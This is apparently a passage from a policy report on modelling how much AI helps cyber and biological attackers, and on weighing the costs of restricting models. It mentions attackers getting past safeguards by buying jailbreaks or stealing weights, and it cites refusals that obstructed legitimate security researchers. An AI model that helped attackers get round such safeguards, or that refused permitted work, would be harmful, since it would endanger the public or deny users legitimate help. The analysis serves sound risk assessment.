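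The two pairs of models with the same type of attacker but different targets are more informative. With the attacker tier fixed at OC3, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm from ransomware when a group attacked small firms, but reduced it when a similar group attacked large ones. The OC4 pair was less clear, because AI increased the number of attackers more for large utilities than for small ones, but successful attacks rose less against the large utilities.

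The two falls in expected harm are probably not real effects. Human experts estimated the AI's effect in only one model, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also much narrower than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 attempts a year, a range that extends to 100, and an average of 25. If a simulated estimate raises the most likely value to 12 but has a range of only 8 to 16, the average falls by about half, even though the higher most likely value suggests an increase.

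### What drives the result

Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) consistently drove the increase in harm. The factor that mattered most in one model could be insignificant in another, though attempts per attacker never mattered most. The simulated experts thought that more attacks would draw more police attention and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to run them.

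The inputs to the model of ransomware against small firms show roughly how this works. The table compares the simulated experts' most likely values without AI and with the upper level of AI. The spread is the 95th percentile of each estimate with AI divided by the 5th. The shares follow from the two formulas above.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase | Spread with AI | Share of the uncertainty |
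|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 18 | 34% | 12-fold | 31% |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 | 13% | 10-fold | 26% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 13% | 44% | 13-fold | 33% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $950,000 | 9% | 4-fold | 10% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a fivefold increase in harm. The shares of this increase are approximate, because a proper attribution would use averages, which can be quite different when the ranges are lopsided. The shares of the uncertainty are on firmer ground. Combining the four spreads as if they were independent and lognormal gives a 91-fold range for the total harm, close to the 96-fold range in the simulation. (The damage spread is for recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.)

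Even if a perfect uplift trial gave researchers the exact chance of success with AI, the estimate of total harm would still span about a 40-fold range, mostly because nobody knows how many groups there would be or how often they would attack. The chance of success matters more with the AI of 2025, contributing about 45% of the uncertainty.

For all nine models, Murray and colleagues calculated how far learning the true value of one factor would shift the whole range of results. Because no single factor explained the range, they conclude that all four contribute similarly. That doesn't quite follow, since one factor could matter far more than the others without explaining the whole range. The ransomware figures mostly support their conclusion, except that damage matters less than the other factors.

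### Why experts disagree about the number of attackers

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as they considered more capable AI, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no such limit.

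The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Correcting a figure that is 70% too low means multiplying it by 3.3, and correcting two of them multiplies the estimated harm by 11. The humans' estimates of the overall increase were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. If the simulated experts' quantities were also too low in the other eight models, their estimates would understate uplift most for attacks where AI mainly adds attackers and attempts. Correcting this could change which tier appears to gain the most.

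Some of the disagreement about numbers comes from disagreement about which resource attackers lack. Some of the experts who discussed ransomware argued that technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining the business. LockBit, which supplied ransomware to other criminals, asked those who wanted to join for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a reputation. AI can't easily provide the deposit or the reputation. Other experts thought new groups could do without a supplier by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries where the law is weak. Even if two assessors agree about what the AI can do, one who thinks attackers mainly lack skill would expect it to create many new groups, while one who thinks they mainly lack money and contacts would expect few.

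The experts also disagreed about groups within the OC3 tier. AI might help the weaker groups and leave the best ones unchanged, which would raise the average chance of success. One counterargument was that weaker groups may carry out few attacks. The experts noted that eight brokers account for 80% of the listings offering access to companies' networks, and thought ransomware attacks were probably just as concentrated among a few groups. If so, doubling the success rate of the weakest half of the tier might add very little harm.

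One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Nine of the 43 people Murray and colleagues approached took part, so one such mistake could noticeably change the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the comparisons between tiers need at least as much caution.

### Testing the $67.9 billion estimate

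Anterola and colleagues expect public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview to add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year, with $49.65 billion (73%) of it coming from the two lowest of their five tiers. They tested how much the total would fall if defenders used AI to cancel part of the harm from those two tiers. The total is also proportional to the assumed cost of existing cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year in their central estimate.

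| Assumption changed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Defenders cancel 25% of the harm from the two lowest tiers | $55.5 billion |
| Defenders cancel 50% | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders cancel 75% | $30.7 billion |
| Defenders cancel all of it | $18.25 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |

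The estimate depends more on the total cost of cybercrime than on which tiers the assessor includes. Leaving out the two lowest tiers divides the estimate by 3.7, while moving the cost of cybercrime from one end of its range to the other changes it tenfold.

Even if both assumptions are as favourable as possible, the added harm is about $3.7 billion a year. That is above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point, so their conclusion that public access is too risky still holds. The reference point is rather easy to exceed, though, because it comes from a California law about damage from a single incident and they compare it, as they acknowledge, with a year's total from many attacks.

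Their conclusion about restricted access is less certain. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. By their guesses, restricting the model to vetted customers would achieve this at the central and low estimates of cybercrime, but not near the top of the range.

These tests don't vary the attackers' resources, and each tier keeps the same assumed skills throughout. The researchers set every input by their own judgement and fitted the inputs to the $500 billion total. Other combinations could produce the same total with more of the harm in the upper tiers, so the 73% figure is not evidence that amateurs matter most.

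Anterola and colleagues varied some details of the middle tier, whose attack chain they took from SaferAI's ransomware model. That chain succeeds about 8% of the time. Varying the chance of moving through the victim's network between 50% and 80%, and the chance of getting the data out between 70% and 95%, gives success rates from about 5% to 12%. This hardly tests the headline estimate, which instead uses the success rate from AISI's simulated network for this tier.

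### Biology

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues define four tiers of attacker: novices with a basic scientific education, semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with PhDs and a laboratory, and state programmes. Each tier would have its own chance of passing each stage of an attack, so an assessor could see how the result changes between tiers. But they assign no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per attack, so they give no estimate of total risk to test.

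The tiers also combine skill with equipment, which would make a group like Aum Shinrikyo hard to place. The expert team has a laboratory and the novice is defined only by education, so comparing them couldn't show whether AI makes up for missing knowledge, missing equipment or both.

Righetti's estimates for AI coaching vary one resource, training. His 30,000 newly capable PhDs would have to be about 67 times as willing to attack as his two million newly capable graduates to add the same number of attackers. Although many of the plotters in Binder's records were educated, a difference that large would be extraordinary.

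That comparison depends heavily on Righetti's assumption that the AI helps an extra 10% of graduates. If it helped only an extra 1%, PhDs would need to be about seven times as willing, which is easier to believe. His figures don't show what would happen if a graduate had $1,000 or $1 million to spend.

### Time as the attacker's main resource

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacker's time as the main variable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one concerns an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The attacker is a lone novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

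Their *uplift model* combines two estimates. A "time-cost" curve gives the novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, and a "willingness to pay" distribution describes how long novices are prepared to keep trying. The average chance of success is

P = sum over t of w(t) × F(t)

where w(t) is the share of novices who would spend time t and F(t) is their chance of success if they do. The developer calculates the risk without the AI, then with it. Safeguards shift the second curve, because time spent getting past them is time the novice can't spend on the attack. The difference between the risk with the safeguarded AI and the risk without any AI is the uplift.

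In the invented example below, getting past the safeguards takes a month, so people who have only a month give up on the AI and work without it.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 15% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 years | 5% | 10% | 20% | 19.5% |
| Average | | 0.73% | 2.55% | 1.66% |

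The safeguards cut the absolute uplift from about 1.8 percentage points to 0.9. They stop the AI from helping most novices, who give up sooner, but barely affect those willing to spend two years. This persistent group is only 5% of novices but accounts for 27% of the uplift without safeguards and 51% with them. If it were 10% of novices, and correspondingly fewer stopped after a month, the uplift with safeguards would rise by about half.

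The more of attackers' time the safeguards waste, the more the estimate depends on how many of them are unusually patient. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating willingness and the curves partly by surveying experts on the threat. That seems unavoidable, but experts have few cases to go on.

The model uses the same distribution of willingness with and without the AI, so it wouldn't capture the "onboarding" effect that Aguirre and colleagues suspected in their hacking trial, where AI may have encouraged novices to continue.

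This model treats an attacker's budget as a fixed limit, although attackers can sometimes use money to save time, for example by buying a working jailbreak instead of spending a month finding one. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by having the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. An attacker with $100,000 could afford jailbreaks that this policy would leave on sale. The safety case excludes such attackers by requiring the developer to show that the AI can add to this class of risk only by helping novices. That claim would be very hard to defend for an AI that also helps trained biologists.

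### Which attacker parameter matters most

The number of people willing to attack, and to keep trying, matters most often in these models. In the ransomware example, it accounts for about a third of both the increase and the uncertainty, though the chance of success has a slightly larger share. In the safety-case example, it becomes more important as safeguards improve. In the worm model, estimates of the chance that at least one experienced group would be willing ranged from 4% to 90%. No factor consistently mattered most in SaferAI's nine models.

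None of these models shows how much the result depends on an attacker's budget alone. SaferAI's models and the worm model fix the budget for each tier, the safety case sets a single limit, and the biological estimates cover training or combine it with equipment. Switching from an OC2 to an OC3 attacker multiplies the budget by 100 but also adds nine people and a lot of experience.

To separate these effects, a modeller would have to vary the attacker's money and skill independently while keeping the target and method the same. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, for setting cyber thresholds. SaferAI's models are already Bayesian networks in which the user changes the AI's benchmark score, and a modeller could add the attacker's budget and skill as inputs.

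Testing three budgets at three levels of skill would be difficult because each human expert would have to give 450 estimates, compared with the 50 each gave for SaferAI's ransomware model. It would be more practical to start with the factors that money most obviously affects, such as the number of groups and how often they attack. These are also among the factors the experts disagreed about most.

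## What it costs to err in each direction

Two assessors can read the same trials and still disagree about whether to restrict a model because they differ on which mistake would be worse. A company may give attackers a useful tool if it misses a dangerous capability, but restricting a harmless model wastes its users' time and may hold up good research.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without restrictions would cause $10 billion of harm over the next year. Restrictions would prevent 80% of that harm but would cost users $400 million in lost work whether or not the model is dangerous. These numbers are invented.

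| Decision | Loss if dangerous (10% likely) | Loss if harmless (90% likely) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without restrictions | $10 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Restrict | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

Restricting the model is the better choice here even though it is probably harmless. In general, restrictions are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

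p* = C / (s × L)

where C is the cost of the restrictions, s the share of the harm they prevent and L the harm without them. In this example, p* is 5%. If the harm were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, p* would be 50%. Halstead and Righetti's rough estimate of the yearly damage that AI could add through computer worms covers the same range, $1–10 billion, so uncertainty about damage alone could decide whether a company should act on a faint suspicion or wait until danger is more likely than not.

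A disagreement about the attacker affects the decision only if it puts the estimates on opposite sides of the break-even point, p*. Suppose p* is 5%. If an assessor who tested specialists put the chance of danger at 2% and one who tested less skilled people put it at 20%, they would make opposite decisions. If their estimates were 10% and 40%, both would restrict the model, and the company wouldn't need to settle the disagreement.

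Raman and colleagues advise erring on the side of safety, which amounts to acting at a low p*. This is sensible when the possible harm is many times the loss from restrictions. Stating both losses lets others check how they compare. It also keeps the caution out of the actor profile, where it could accidentally lower the measured uplift.

Restrictions can also be temporary. If the $400 million accrues evenly over the year, restricting a harmless model for three months costs $100 million. If tests could settle the question in that time, the expected loss would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.33 billion. But a company can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them.

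### Restricting before the evidence is in

Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model with ASL-3 protections and described the step as precautionary and provisional. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

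Both companies had reversed the burden of proof, so that a model got stricter safeguards unless they could show it didn't need them. This is a reasonable response to slow experiments. The large laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, and by the time its results appeared in 2026, companies had released several newer ones. The drawback is that unless somebody later checks the provisional classification, the company keeps paying for the restrictions and never learns whether it needed them.

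OpenAI put early controls on Astra in August 2026 and applied the Critical label 25 days later, making this a quicker test of precaution. If the company had been wrong to suspect that Astra was Critical, the controls would have slowed its work for a few weeks.

Anthropic was less cautious about its upper biological threshold. It didn't give Mythos 5 a precautionary CB-2 label, even though the case was less clear than for earlier models. The label mattered less this time because crossing CB-2 would have changed fairly little. A company worried about missing a dangerous capability should worry most about thresholds that trigger large changes in safeguards.

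Companies can also restrict who gets a model. According to Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. It later released Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards, to the public, but all users lost access after a US export-control directive in June 2026. Cutting off everyone takes the model away from harmless users as well as attackers.

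### What restrictions cost legitimate users

In cyber security, defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to both criminals and a hospital's security team. Restrictions may therefore allow some attacks that defenders would otherwise have prevented, so restricting a model isn't automatically the cautious choice.

Half the AI users in RAND's hacking trial met refusals, which gives a rough idea of how often safeguards obstruct legitimate research. Ordinary security work would probably lead to fewer refusals, because the trial's tasks were deliberately offensive.

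The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff or money to meet strict vetting requirements and could lose access to useful AI. A large bank can assign someone to complete the paperwork, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not bother. Monitoring can also flag harmless research as abuse. The Forum doesn't estimate how much legitimate work vetting or monitoring prevents, so a company that wanted to calculate p* would have to guess C as well as L.

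The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* acknowledges the harm in both mistakes. It is part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, and it covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. They also recognise the value of safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which take more technical effort than blunter methods.

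More precise safeguards make caution easier to justify. If better filters halved the cost of restrictions in the example to $200 million, p* would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the company could justify restrictions on weaker evidence. Companies and regulators could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by paying for better safeguards, even without learning anything new about attackers.

### Different attackers call for different safeguards

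The share of harm that a safeguard prevents depends on who is attacking. Suppose that refusals prevent 80% of the harm from novices but only 10% of the harm from well-funded groups, which can get around them. If all the harm came from well-funded groups, p*, the break-even chance of danger, would be 40% instead of 5%. At a 10% chance of danger, refusals would then do more harm than good, and the company would need to consider other safeguards, such as vetting its customers or protecting the weights against theft.

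In the first round of their survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti also asked about three release policies, again assuming that AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits.

- *Open release.* The company publishes the weights without safeguards.
- *Restricted access.* The company keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and guards against jailbreaks. Its security can probably stop an individual hacker who makes a moderate effort to steal the model.
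- *Early access for defenders.* The public gets the restricted version for four months, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted organisations that hunt for software flaws use an unrestricted one. The company then publishes the weights without safeguards.

The median expert and the median forecaster thought that a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage would be less likely under either alternative than under open release. Respondents disagreed strongly about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small.

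They generally thought that restricting access would most affect hobbyists and individual professionals, because more sophisticated attackers could get past the protections. They also noted that malicious users would still be hard to tell from legitimate researchers. Many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and offer elite exploits as a service. A company that had protected its weights only against unskilled attackers could then fail to stop even those attackers, since they could buy what the model refused to give them.

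Early access works only if defenders fix flaws before attackers get the model. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, because defenders have many systems to protect and may have many flaws to fix. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. If installation takes three months, defenders have only the first of the four months to find a flaw and write the fix.

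Some respondents also argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel the benefit. Halstead and Righetti expect defenders to start gaining a more lasting advantage about 6–12 months after they get the AI tools, as developers replace old software with AI-tested versions. A four-month head start would end at least two months before that. The head start would also do little against a state with a comparable model, so the right length depends partly on which attackers the company wants to delay.

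### What companies should write down about attackers

To judge these decisions, people need to know which attackers the company had in mind. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state which intentions they considered and to describe detailed scenarios, including the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, and the estimated impact. But the Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open whether a company should treat a gain spread over many novices differently from one that lets a single actor carry out a large attack.

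In its draft guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls for more documentation. Developers would record a list of threat profiles, how they chose them, why they think the list covers enough, and how they will update it. Each profile would link an attacker to the chain of tasks needed to cause harm and identify the tasks where the model could help. For tests of safeguards, developers would also record the testers' expertise, resources, time and level of access to the model.

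In RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), researchers commenting on the first draft said developers needed more specific recommendations about threat profiles. The second draft, published four months later, suggests three non-state attackers for chemical and biological misuse:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
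- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources

These examples are better than a single scale from weak to strong, because the lone scientist and the organised group have different strengths. The draft also suggests assessing how well each attacker can use AI, including whether they could retrain a model or get round its safeguards. An assessor who did this would notice that a novice in biology might be an expert in AI.

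The EU code has more legal weight than either of these documents. The European Commission requires signatories to define and justify tiers of risk and to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must also set a security goal that names the attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That requirement concerns attackers who might steal the model, who can be quite different from those who would misuse it through an ordinary account.

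The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that companies may be able to publish broad categories of attacker and the general method, but may need to share detailed profiles and risk estimates for particular scenarios with a smaller audience. Under this guidance, a company could probably publish an uplift result for "individuals with a relevant PhD", and outsiders would learn much more from it than from a statement that the model had passed.

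### Reporting more than one profile

A practical minimum would be to report results for two actor profiles, one modest and one well resourced, with absolute and relative uplift for each. Readers could then see whether experts gain little while novices gain a lot, or the reverse. In the invented results below, neither profile would be enough on its own.

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
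|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 points |
| Expert teams | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |

The weakness is that the company can still choose which result triggers action. A company would restrict this model if its threshold were a tripling of novices' success rate or a ten-point gain among experts. It could release the same model if its threshold were a ten-point gain among novices or a doubling of experts' success rate. All four thresholds sound reasonable, and the published numbers would be accurate under any of them.

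To prevent this, the company would have to publish the rule before testing. One option is to act if either profile reaches its limit. Microsoft's highest cyber threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes in its report, already works this way. A model reaches it if it gives a low-skilled actor meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. "Meaningful" still leaves room for judgement, but Microsoft can't clear a model by showing that just one of these two kinds of attacker gains little.

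Restricting a model when either of two tests flags it causes more false alarms than requiring both to flag it. Suppose that each test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Restricting on either flag would catch 96% of dangerous models and restrict about 10% of harmless ones, while requiring both would catch 64% and restrict 0.25%. With the losses in the first table, the expected loss is about $0.31 billion if either flag is enough and $0.51 billion if both are required. Requiring both would be better if restrictions cost more than about $2.2 billion, rather than the $0.4 billion assumed here.

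Publishing a rule doesn't stop a company from choosing convenient attacker profiles or changing them later. Outside testing would help, and the EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers. The European Commission also requires them to keep a dated changelog of how and why they update their frameworks. If a company wrote its attacker profiles into its framework, outsiders could use the changelog to see whether it changed them before or after it tested the model.
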